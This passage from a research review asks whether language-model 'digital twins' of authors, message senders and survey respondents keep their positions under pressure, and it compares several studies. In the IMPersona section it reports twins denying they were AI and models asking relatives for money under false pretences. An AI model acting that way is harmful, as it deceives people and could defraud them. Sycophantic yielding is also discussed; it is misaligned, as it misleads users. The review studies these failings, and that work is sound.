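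Each answer was a single turn. The researchers treated an answer as finished when the model reached a stop sequence or wrote the word "Interviewer", which would have introduced a follow-up question invented by the model. Vice reported that outsiders could not use the model directly. The researchers stress that this was not a Turing test, which requires substantial back-and-forth. They assume that Dennett experts would have reliably distinguished the model from Dennett in a proper one, partly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens of text. In a long argument, the model's first statement of its view would have dropped out of the input. Current models largely avoid this problem because they can take in more text.

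The experiment tested style and stated positions. Its evidence about firmness is indirect and comes from comparing the four answers to a single question.

The model was asked whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. In one answer, it wrote that some existing robots already have them, and cited the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. In another, it wrote that building one would be very difficult and that it didn't know of anybody working on it. In a third, it wrote that a chess computer's internal representations are as much a fiction as anything else people invent to explain its behaviour. In the last, it urged the reader to go and build such a robot. The answers roughly agree that a robot could have beliefs, but they conflict on whether one exists and whether anyone is trying to build one.

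Strasser and colleagues asked the Dennett model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers amounted to a probable yes, and two to a no or probable no. None gave what the researchers regard as Dennett's actual view, that an AI could in principle be conscious but that the notion of phenomenal consciousness is misleading, even for people.

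The hypothetical user who tells the model three times that it is wrong would be disputing a different claim depending on which of its four answers about free will came up first. One answer was that people have free will. Another was only that there are different types of freedom, which gives the user hardly any claim to dispute. More experts chose this answer than chose Dennett's own. The third was that *Freedom Evolves*, which Dennett published in 2003, would appear the following year, and that its first chapter discussed "the illusion of free will". The fourth was a complaint that most people don't want any freedom worth having.

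Within a single paragraph, the model's answer on animal suffering included the claim that it is "very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer", a comparison between treating animals well and treating a stone well, and a claim that nobody can treat a dog badly, which the next sentence contradicted. Experts rated this answer 1.20 out of 5, tied for the lowest of all forty answers. The other answer rated 1.20 described consciousness as one of the universe's "great unmeasured forces", but ordinary participants rated it 3.59. A reader who doesn't know an author's work may not notice when a model's answers depart from the author's position, whether immediately or after an hour of argument.

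The model produced each answer in a separate run, with no pressure and no access to the other answers, so the variation among them doesn't show yielding. But it would make yielding hard to measure. If a model gives each of two incompatible answers half the time, asking it twice in separate conversations will produce a mismatch half the time, even if nobody argues with it. Within one conversation, the first answer stays in the input and probably makes the second more consistent with it, but a tester would still need a control conversation without the challenge, as in Huang and Zhang's test. They found that pressure works best where a model's own answers are split, which suggests that the Dennett model would have been easiest to move on questions such as AI consciousness.

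Some of the variation came from the temperature setting rather than the training. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, and Strasser and colleagues used GPT-3's default of 0.7. When they tried 0.4 and 0.25, the answers became more alike, and more of them were evasive ones that opened with "There is no easy answer to this question". A low temperature could therefore make a fine-tuned model look steadier without changing its weights. Dennett answered each question only once, so the study can't compare the model's variation with how much his own answers might have varied.

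Dennett's written answer to the robot question was that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts picked it, while eleven picked the answer about Brooks. Yet Dennett was famous for arguing that anything has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to predict its behavior, and he had said this of chess machines. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still insisted that chess computers are very limited agents with beliefs about where the pieces are.

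Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, instead attributes the model's answer to the balance of views in Dennett's writing. Dennett had become much more sceptical of AI by the end of his career, but only a small part of his writing expressed that scepticism. The model, which the team called DigiDan, gave the view that dominated the corpus, and was arguably truer to that corpus than Dennett was. Schwitzgebel concludes that a replica is a snapshot or an average of what a person has produced over time.

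Under the two accounts, Dennett would have replied differently to an obvious objection, that he had long credited chess machines with beliefs. If the letter is the better guide, he would have qualified his answer immediately. If he had moved on, he might have said that he no longer thought so. He would not simply have repeated himself in either case, so a test that treated repetition as firmness would have given the real Dennett a lower score. A model that stuck to its answer about Brooks would have been defending a view he had stopped stating in that form.

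A reader of the essay proposed giving recent writing more weight in training. Schwitzgebel replied that this should be possible, but that relying heavily on a small corpus risks strange or unstable results. Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. A model with fixed weights can give up a position during a conversation, but it will start the next conversation with its original position.

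Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, describes a trade-off between fidelity to the existing corpus and novelty. A completely faithful replica could only quote its author, so it would never concede anything, but it also couldn't answer an objection the author hadn't already answered in print. The more freedom a replica has to compose new replies, the more its responses to objections probably depend on the starting model's tendencies.

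The 2025 essay reinterprets the answers from 2022 and reports no new conversation with the model. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now put the same objections to both him and the model.

### A philosopher's chatbot in conversation

No published study appears to have tested whether a model fine-tuned on a philosopher's or public intellectual's work keeps its positions when someone argues with it over several turns. The nearest case is Peter Singer AI, a chatbot that Sankalpa Ghose made with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. *Is that what I think like?* (Ghose, 2025) describes gathering Singer's writings, choosing priority topics and writing rules for the character. It does not mention fine-tuning, so the chatbot may only have been prompted to imitate him.

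The philosopher Matti Häyry, who knows Singer well, interviewed the chatbot about which beings are sentient and what follows ethically. The conversation appeared in a journal as *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025). In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025), Häyry calls the experience "almost authentic". He found the answers close to what he would expect from Singer, except that they tended to avoid confrontation at some crucial points. Singer had the same impression, but thought the chatbot got nothing really wrong.

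Singer is the only person in these cases who commented on how his twin handled disagreement, and he found it milder than he is. This is probably because Ghose told the chatbot to give "excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times", rather than because of Singer's writing or the underlying model. Ghose calls the result an artistic choice, a portrait of Singer's public persona. A similar instruction could also soften a fine-tuned twin, so a tester measuring the effect of training would have to remove it or give it to the untrained model too.

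Avoiding confrontation is also different from yielding, since a chatbot can decline to attack the user's view and still keep its own. Neither Häyry nor Singer reported that this chatbot gave up a position. The philosopher Nigel Warburton did not find it mild, and complained in *Everyday Philosophy* of a "hectoring, evangelical tone". Both impressions could be right if the chatbot lectured in general but backed away from a direct clash, or they may come from different conversations.

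Users exchanged more than 80,000 messages with the chatbot in the months after its release in September 2024. Ghose says these included taunts and philosophical arguments. The messages could show how often the chatbot gave in, and Singer could say where he would have done the same.

### CharacterBot and the essays of Lu Xun

Since the Dennett model, researchers have tested models' positions more systematically, but still without challenging those positions. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to capture the thought as well as the prose of Lu Xun, a Chinese writer known for his critical essays on society and culture. They built CharacterBot by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on 638 of his essays from 17 collections.

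Training has four tasks. In the first, the model predicts the next token of the essays, both as Lu Xun wrote them and in a version that turns his first-person statements into reports of what "Lu Xun discusses" or "points out". The purpose is to tie each view to its author. The other three tasks use exercises that GPT-4o generated from the essays, and a held-out tenth of each set serves as the test:

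- Multiple-choice questions address the model as "you" and ask for the view that a particular essay supports. They measure stated positions.
- Open questions ask it to explain such a view in its own words. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, scores the content and the style of each answer separately.
- Rewriting exercises give the model a neutral version of one of Lu Xun's sentences to put back into his style.

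CharacterBot uses a variant of LoRA that shares one of the two small matrices across all tasks and trains a separate copy of the other for each task.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B without this training | GPT-4o | CharacterBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, share correct | 0.787 | 0.734 | 0.880 |
| Open questions, content (1 to 5) | 2.828 | 3.214 | 3.214 |
| Open questions, style (1 to 5) | 2.818 | 2.542 | 2.885 |
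| Rewriting, style match | 0.456 | 0.471 | 0.937 |

Training CharacterBot, a Qwen model, on Lu Xun's published works clearly improved its grasp of his positions, but improved its imitation of his sentences more. Its largest gain by far was in rewriting, where the prompt supplies the content. On a multiple-choice test of roughly 190 questions, it answered about 18 more correctly than Qwen without this training. The content of its open answers only matched that of GPT-4o, which had no special training on Lu Xun, although two human judges with literary expertise preferred CharacterBot, by 3.758 to 3.492.

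The multiple-choice questions also test only positions that Lu Xun had already written down, because Wang and colleagues required each question to rest directly on an essay, with no extrapolation. One question asks why literature in China has not changed much. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-school figures, while CharacterBot chose the essay's own explanation, that there had been no real revolution for literature to reflect. This shows that CharacterBot could choose the right view from four options when nobody was recommending a different one.

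The same questions would make a good test of firmness. A user could argue for the old-school figures for three turns, as in the test by Tan and colleagues, and then ask the question again, with Qwen before fine-tuning as the control. There is little reason to expect CharacterBot to do much better than its starting model, because none of its four training tasks contains a conversation and each training question ends with the first answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, nearly always gave way in Tan and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues list "long-term consistency in beliefs" among the things they did not explore.

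Even a good score would not show whether Lu Xun would have resisted the same pressure, because he died in 1936 and cannot be tested. The closest substitute would be to keep some of his published replies to critics out of the training data, give the model the critics' objections, and compare the concessions in its replies with those in his.

### Bloggers and novelists

Other recent work on authors is about style alone. In August 2026, Sawant's *PERSONALBENCH* compared ways of prompting a model, without changing its weights, to write like each of 50 bloggers, using posts from around 1999 to 2004. One prompt said nothing about the blogger. The others supplied sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or a comparison of the blogger's posts with other bloggers' posts, along with measurements such as average sentence length.

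The main measure was LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognise when two texts have the same author. Sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and sets by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the blogger they were imitating, so by this measure they were less like that person than a random other blogger was. The best prompt scored only 0.024 higher than the one with no information. The gap between the imitations and the real posts may be somewhat inflated, because LUAR was not trained on machine-written text and the model, unlike the bloggers, was writing from a short summary. The prompts did have some effect, since LUAR could be used to identify quite well which blogger a given imitation was aimed at, but the starting model's own style was much stronger than anything the prompts added. If a habit as visible as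 style persists this strongly despite prompting, the habit of agreeing with the user may persist too, though Sawant did not test that.

Sawant also found a flaw in a common way of scoring twins. A second language model listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the imitations for them. Imitations written from a style profile showed 54 percent of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43 percent. The profile and the checklist were made in a similar way, so the scoring rewarded the model for following a description. A test of firmness could fail in the same way. If the checklist described somebody as stubborn, a model that never conceded would score higher than the actual person, who sometimes concedes.

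Sawant expects that closing the gap in style will take training, and evidence from novelists supports this. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, compete with language models at imitating acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The same writers judged the results blind and never judged their own. When the models were prompted with twenty sample excerpts, the judges found the human imitation closer to the author's style in 72.0 percent of pairs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and the judges found the model's version closer in 81.1 percent. For writing quality, the judges preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of pairs before fine-tuning, but the model's in 62.2 percent afterward.

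*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which covers the same contest, reports that after fine-tuning, the odds ratio for stylistic fidelity was 8.16 in the model's favour among trained writers and 16.65 among general readers, where 1 would mean no preference. The model was competing with trained writers who were also imitating the novelists. The novelists' own passages served only as the reference for style, because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The result therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a novelist better than a trained writer can, but not that it can pass for the novelist.

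The experiment with novelists' books is still much stronger evidence that style transfers than the Dennett experiment, but it doesn't test whether positions do. Every test prompt set out in detail what the passage should contain, so the model never had to know what the author thought. In training, GPT-4o summarised each excerpt from a novelist's books, and the model learned to turn the summary back into the novelist's prose. Every example therefore taught the model to write up content supplied in the instruction. The Dennett model was trained with empty prompts, so it was not taught to do this.

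This kind of training could make a model less firm. The content in the examples always came from the author's own books, so no example showed an author refusing to write something. A model of Dennett trained the same way might well put any claim it was given into his voice, though nobody has tested this. A user who wanted it to renounce free will could, without arguing, ask for 300 words in which Dennett admits he was wrong, and the model would probably supply them in convincing prose.

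## Models trained on a person's private messages

Private messages record how a person responds when somebody else picks the subject, which books mostly leave out. Friends ask for favours, propose plans and contradict each other, and the person agrees, refuses or argues back. An archive also keeps the message each reply answers, so a developer can train a model to predict the reply from that message. If the archive contains enough quarrels, this training rewards the model for learning when the person gives in.

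A person's private messages may not contain many examples of that person resisting pressure. *The elementary forms of digital communication* classified messages between friends and found that confirmation or agreement was the most frequent kind of information, appearing in 11.1 percent of texts. Derision appeared in 5.6 percent, some of it presumably affectionate. Messages between couples may contain more conflict, since young couples tend to use messengers to discuss topics that could threaten the relationship, according to *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*.

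Training on the human side of conversations seems to make models less compliant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a Llama model on what people had typed in about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. In one test, the model being tested played a user who asked a factual question, and the assistant said it was unsure and offered to help with something else. The trained model stuck to its question 94.65 percent of the time, compared with 78.05 percent for an assistant version of Llama of the same size, prompted to play a user, and 70.95 percent for GPT-4o. *DIAL* (2025) similarly reports that prompted models made unrealistically compliant users, while models fine-tuned on real conversations ran into problems about as often as real users did.

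Naous and colleagues measured firmness about a request, learned from a whole population. They give no figure for real people on the same test, so their model may be firmer than the people it learned from. A twin has to learn one person's firmness about opinions, and from a much smaller archive.

### Ten years of one volunteer's messages

The Individual Turing Test (Guo et al., March 2026) used one volunteer's message archive. After cleaning, the archive held 72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations, or about 1.16 million tokens. Conversations averaged six messages of about 16 tokens each, so a typical exchange was too short for much argument.

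The cleaning may also have removed evidence of firmness. Guo and colleagues paired messages with replies using a five-minute window and deleted repetitive replies that carried little information, such as acknowledgements. People tend to accept quickly by text and refuse slowly, so a short window probably loses more refusals than acceptances. Slow replies are common. In three weeks of messages between pairs of young Americans, collected for *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025), the median gap before a reply was 2.22 minutes but the mean was 20.98. Deleting repetitive replies may also have removed concessions, because people often give in by text with just "ok" or "fine".

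Guo and colleagues built five versions of the twin, all on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. One used LoRA alone, another retrieval alone, and a third A-Mem, a system that organises past text into linked memories. The last two combined LoRA with retrieval or with A-Mem. The researchers applied small LoRA additions, with a rank of 4 (the number of columns in B), to only two kinds of weight matrix. Full fine-tuning had made the model substantially worse.

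The volunteer and the five twins answered 30 prompts about daily life and 30 about opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading news. Judges saw the six answers to each prompt in random order and ranked them by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

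The twins fooled the strangers, who significantly preferred the version with A-Mem and no fine-tuning to the volunteer's own answers. Similarly, in the Dennett experiment, people who mostly had never heard of him could barely pick out his answers. But the friends put the volunteer's answer first more often than any twin's, and its advantage over the strongest twin, LoRA with A-Mem, was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

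In the friends' direct comparisons, LoRA with retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69.4 percent of cases and LoRA alone in 61.4 percent. LoRA alone beat retrieval alone in 60.8 percent. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat the comparisons as independent even though the same seven friends made all of them. Fine-tuning helped mostly with daily talk, while retrieval and memory helped mostly with opinions.

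Lee and colleagues found a similar limit to fine-tuning. Each of their ten participants talked with two partners, so the researchers could fine-tune a model on one conversation and test it on the other. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.77 in predicting whether the speaker's next message would reflect on their own feelings or thoughts, and from 0.40 to 0.62 for clarifying and follow-up questions. But the content of the predicted messages came no closer to what the speaker wrote, although the next message in casual chat is hard for anyone to predict.

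Retrieval doesn't guarantee the right opinion either. When asked about films, the twin with retrieval alone named action and fantasy, while the one that combined retrieval with LoRA said mostly science fiction. Guo and colleagues use these answers to illustrate style and detail, and don't give the volunteer's own answer. One person may well like all three genres, but a tester would want to know which answer the twin should defend.

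Giving the twin with LoRA and A-Mem more message history brought its wording closer to the volunteer's, up to about eight years of messages. Beyond that, the match stopped improving and got slightly worse. A twin that retrieves a message from nine years ago could defend a view the volunteer has since dropped.

### The question about big cities

One opinion prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The twin with LoRA alone generated a reply calling it a tough question, stating that both "have their own appeal" and asking what the user thought. The twin with LoRA and A-Mem generated a reply stating that it couldn't really live in a small city, which is stronger than anything the volunteer wrote.

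The noncommittal answer shows that a model fine-tuned on someone's messages can fail to state a preference that the person states readily. It doesn't show yielding, because nobody had pushed the model and it had taken no position to give up. It also doesn't show how often the model fails to state the preference, because Guo and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.85, high enough that the model might have chosen big cities on another run.

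The cause of this answer is also unclear. The training may never have taught the model this preference, Qwen may tend to balance any two options, or the volunteer may often answer a question with a question. The twin that used retrieval without fine-tuning also ended its reply with "What about you?", which suggests the cause is Qwen, though the retrieved messages could have prompted it. Asking the question twenty times in fresh conversations, with and without the LoRA addition, would help distinguish these explanations.

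Evasive answers would distort a test of firmness. If a user argued for small towns, this twin would have stated no preference to abandon, so a scorer counting abandoned positions would record it as perfectly firm. The tester therefore has to check that the twin reliably states the person's view before challenging it.

The judges' rankings can't establish that. On this question, the judges placed the noncommittal reply narrowly above the reply from the twin with retrieval alone, even though the latter leaned towards big cities, which was roughly the volunteer's opinion. The noncommittal reply probably ranked higher because it sounded more like the volunteer.

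### Three-minute chats with fine-tuned twins

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built twins of 12 people and tested them in conversation, whereas Guo and colleagues' judges read single replies. In the test, 114 participants who knew those people chatted for three minutes with either the person or a twin, then rated their partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human").

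Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the twins using LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model. Each training example paired the conversation so far, including any objection or request, with the person's actual reply. They treated messages up to six hours apart as one conversation, which keeps many of the slow refusals that a five-minute window would lose. However, they chose LoRA partly because it preserved the conversational abilities Llama had gained from assistant training, and it may also have preserved Llama's tendency to agree.

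| Partner | Judged human | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, with memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
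| The actual person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Fine-tuning on the full archive worked much better than prompting, even though the prompted models were far more capable. Adding a memory system to the best fine-tuned model raised its ratings on personal topics and slightly lowered them on general ones, where style matters more. The overall increase with memory, from 42 to 44 percent, is well within the margin of error.

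Shi and colleagues report that the fine-tuned twins sometimes switched topics or opinions abruptly mid-chat, more than the prompted ones did. They suspect that real messages often respond to events outside the conversation, so the training data contain changes of direction with no visible cause. A model trained on such data might learn that its person changes their mind for no reason. Shi and colleagues don't say how often opinions changed or whether the other person had objected first, so it is unclear whether the twins were yielding to pressure.

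Participants did not always notice the inconsistency. One twin wrote that it had skipped an insane number of classes, then that it had skipped only homework, and finally that its answer was "none". The participant gave it 7 out of 7 and praised its authenticity. People judging whether they are talking to their friend may overlook contradictions that should count against the model in a test of firmness.

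The twins debated whether cereal is a soup, whether a hot dog is a sandwich and which airplane seat is best. People disagree on these questions, but few would mind losing the argument, and a three-minute debate leaves time for only a few exchanges.

The twins held firm on one point, staying in character and deflecting when participants asked outright whether they were AI. Their prompt told them they were human and not an AI, so they were following an instruction more than showing anything learned from the person. The prompt could also make the twins do things the person would presumably have refused to do. All the models Shi and colleagues tested eventually took part in scenarios where the twin asked for money under false pretences. In one, Claude posed as an injured son or daughter and asked the mother for help with medical bills.

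### Ten minutes of planning a rescue

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, the target and an imitator, and then has to pick the real one. The AI twin imitated the paper's lead author without fine-tuning. For each reply, Gemini 1.5 Pro received up to 50 passages retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages, along with the author's personality scores, a description of his style and his short autobiography.

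Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues played without being told that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the twin played against a friend who was imitating the author, and the interrogators picked the twin as the real author in seven. In twenty more rounds, the twin played against the author, and the interrogators picked the author in 13. Random guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second about a quarter of the time. These results therefore aren't enough to establish that the twin was more convincing than the friends or less convincing than the author. The comparison with the author is also limited because he was answering two chats at once in those rounds.

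Players had to plan how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. These scenarios produced lively discussion without favouring anyone, but they put little pressure on players' positions because everyone wanted the same outcome. If one player proposed using a crane to rescue the elephant and another preferred a lift, the first could easily switch, and a sensible person often would. The author had no settled view on rescuing elephants that he would have to give up. His autobiography did cover his politics and religion, but the rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to the plan.

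The planning topics may reveal little about identity. In 30 earlier rounds with only human players, interrogators identified their friend 17 times, which is also indistinguishable from chance. In interviews, most groups said they had relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emoji, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences.

One friend noticed something close to a lack of firmness. He called the other player incompetent, got no response, and said that the author "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the prompt may be the cause, because it told the model to stay on topic and never to repeat a message, which ruled out the simplest way of standing firm, repeating a point. The twin still often reused the same phrasing, but this only made it less convincing.

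In *Towards the "Digital Me"*, Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loss in a digital twin of an invented man called Martin. They wrote chats in which Martin kept badgering his friend Peter to watch a television series, and gave them to a system built on GPT-4o with prompting and retrieval. When Peter told the twin that he had stopped watching, it used Martin's slang and emoji but was calm and encouraging where Martin would have been annoyed. The twin reproduced Martin's style better than his readiness for confrontation, although it had examples of both. However, this was one exchange with a fictional character, and it concerned applying pressure rather than resisting it.

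### What a live test of firmness would need

To test firmness, the interrogator would have to try to change the other player's mind. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* paired people who strongly disagreed about a controversial topic, had them discuss it for ten minutes by video, voice or text, and measured their attitudes before and after. In a version for twins, the same opponent would argue by text with the person in one session and the twin in another, without knowing which was which. The controls would be the starting model and conversations of the same length without any challenge.

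The opponent's relationship to the person has to stay the same, because people behave differently with different people. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants kept the same emotional manner with both partners, while others adapted. Wellyanto and colleagues found that an early twin that used only WhatsApp messages, mostly with family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. Someone may give way to a parent on a point they wouldn't concede to a flatmate. A twin trained on both sets of messages could learn an average that fits neither relationship, unless its input includes the speaker's identity.

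Such a test would also need more data than these games collected. Suppose a person keeps 90 percent of their positions under some kind of pressure and the twin keeps 65 percent. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to challenge the person and the twin roughly 40 independent times each, and repeat this for every other kind of pressure. Ten-minute conversations on 40 questions would take the person nearly seven hours.

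An easier test, like the one possible with Lu Xun's replies to his critics, would keep some of the archived arguments out of the training data and check whether the model concedes when the person did. This can test only one reply at a time, because once the model answers differently from the person, the friend's recorded next message may no longer make sense. Testing whether the model holds out for a whole argument still requires a live opponent.

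## Survey-respondent twins compared with the people they copy

Survey researchers have asked large numbers of people and their twins the same questions, which the builders of author and message twins have rarely done. Nearly all of the survey twins rely on prompting alone, so the results can't show how fine-tuning affects resistance to pressure. The comparisons are still useful, and one measured how much the positions of 1,001 people and their twins changed on a policy.

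### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers usually judge a twin's accuracy against the person's own consistency. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, then put the transcript of about 6,500 words into a model's prompt. They divided the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency in answering the same questions two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 percent of their answers and the twin matches 60 percent, the twin scores 0.75.

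According to the summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), the twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Adding the person's survey answers to the transcript raised this to 0.86, while a prompt with only demographic facts scored 0.74. The twins scored lower, at 0.66, in economic games, where people choose what to do with money instead of describing their views. A test of firmness is more like the games, because it also depends on what the person does.

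*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building such twins. A sample of 2,058 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, answered 500 questions in three waves early in 2025, then answered 88 of them again in a fourth. The whole survey took an average of 2.42 hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and classic experiments on bias. Several of the traits might be related to firmness, including agreeableness, the need for definite answers and the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to suit others. But the survey recorded no arguments, and the closest it came to measuring resistance was a game in which people could turn down an unfair split of money at a cost to themselves.

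When people answered the same questions again about two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones with 81.72 percent accuracy. On a rating scale, accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the two answers as a share of the scale's length. The twins reached about 72 percent, or 88 percent of the human figure, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested. People's answers drifted noticeably even though nobody had tried to change them, so a test of firmness that challenges people and questions them again later needs a control group to distinguish drift from yielding.

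### Telling one person from another

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited members of this panel back for 19 new studies on subjects from luxury goods to political donations, and ran the same studies on their twins. A total of 1,784 people took part, according to the announcement of the study's publication in *Science Advances*, carried by Scimex as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of one person's survey in its prompt.

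Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party. The difference was well within chance. Dividing accuracy by people's consistency on retest, about 0.817, makes the scores look better than they are. The full twins would then score 92 percent and the demographic twins 91, but random answers would score 77. These ratios are rough because the retest figure comes from different questions.

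Accuracy also doesn't show whether a twin has captured anything individual. Suppose three people answer 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. A program that answers 4 for all of them has an accuracy of 0.78. Another that answers 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 puts the three people in the right order, but its accuracy is only 0.79. Correlation measures this ordering, and personal data did improve it. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation between people and twins rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full survey, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

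That question was unusually favourable. The average correlation was a weak 0.197. If answers followed a bell curve, the twins' answers would correctly rank two people about 56 percent of the time at that correlation, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The match was particularly low on political questions, and it was also lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. Arguments about opinions often involve politics and socially acceptable answers.

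The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a study of privacy in online advertising, all 604 twins in the three mildest scenarios gave the lowest possible rating, which meant no violation of privacy. The people they copied disagreed with each other and averaged between 1.7 and 2.7 on the same scale. A twin that gives the same first answer as every other twin is a poor subject for testing one person's resistance to pressure, because that answer may not reflect the person's own position.

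Some of the limit lies in the survey data. A conventional statistical model given the same personal data, plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, still had a correlation below 0.29. Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with other data. They built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. Their best correlation was 0.590, which by the same calculation would order two people correctly about 70 percent of the time. But the questions came from the same panel survey as the data in the prompt, and someone's answers about work and family probably reveal a good deal about their other answers in such a survey. The mega-study is the better guide to how a person reacts to an argument, because that is a new kind of question.

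Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied how they built the twins. When the prompt drew on all the available data, giving the model a person's raw questions and answers produced more accurate twins than giving it a written summary. Letting the model reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy. These gains are in how well the twins reproduced stated positions, and nobody in the study disputed a twin's answer.

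### One fine-tuned model for the whole panel

The mega-study's supplement compares prompting alone with prompting combined with fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 survey, with one training example per person. The model received all the questions with the answers blanked out and had to reproduce the survey with that person's answers filled in. It predicted each answer partly from the person's earlier ones, so it could learn which answers tend to occur together in one person. After training the model for three passes over the data, the researchers gave it each person's survey in the prompt, as they had with the ordinary model, and ran the 19 studies.

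The fine-tuned version did not significantly outperform ordinary GPT-4.1. It had also become worse at following instructions, and the researchers had to rewrite their prompts to get answers in the right format.

This is weak evidence about author-specific models. The whole panel shared one set of weights, so everything specific to a person still came from the prompt. At best, the model had learned how people's survey answers relate to each other, which is different from learning how one person argues. The supplement averages the comparison over all outcomes and gives no separate result for changes of mind.

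The researchers also tried Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that another team had fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Centaur was more accurate than the original Llama model but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Adding a summary of the person to the prompt improved the correlation for both Llama and Centaur, so training on human behaviour in general did not replace information about the individual.

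Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise later work in which Centaur's developers reported that training after pretraining makes models less like people in such experiments. In that work, too, giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. This supports the earlier concern that an assistant model is a poor starting point for a twin, though the experiments measured choices, not resistance to argument.

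### Arguing against one's own view

One of the 19 studies, "Obedient Twins", comes close to a matched test of firmness. Developers train language models to be obedient and deferential, and Peng and colleagues asked whether this makes twins follow survey instructions more readily than people do. If so, a twin told to consider the other side might abandon its attitude more easily than the person it copies.

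The 1,001 participants first rated the statement that America should have a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). They then thought about the opposing view, wrote one argument for it that they found personally compelling, and rated the statement again. The twins did the same, with slightly different instructions. Shifts towards the opposing view counted as positive, and shifts away from it as negative.

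The twins yielded less than the people they copied, moving 2.80 points on average compared with 6.17. After adjusting for starting attitudes, the difference was 3.45 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

This doesn't conflict with the high rates at which assistant models yield to users, because no user disagreed with the twins. Each twin wrote the opposing argument itself, and nothing in the survey indicated that anyone wanted it to change its rating, so it had nobody to be sycophantic toward. A twin could move by 3 points in this test and still give way completely to a user who told it three times that it was wrong.

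People also varied far more than their twins in how far they moved, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from the average, was 14.80 points for people and 2.43 for twins. Some people must have moved a long way, and others probably not at all or in the opposite direction, while the twins mostly made a small concession or none. Even if the twins' movements had put everyone in the right order, from most movable to least, the gap between a person's movement and their twin's would still have had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the two had been unrelated, it would have been 15.

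### Who changes their mind

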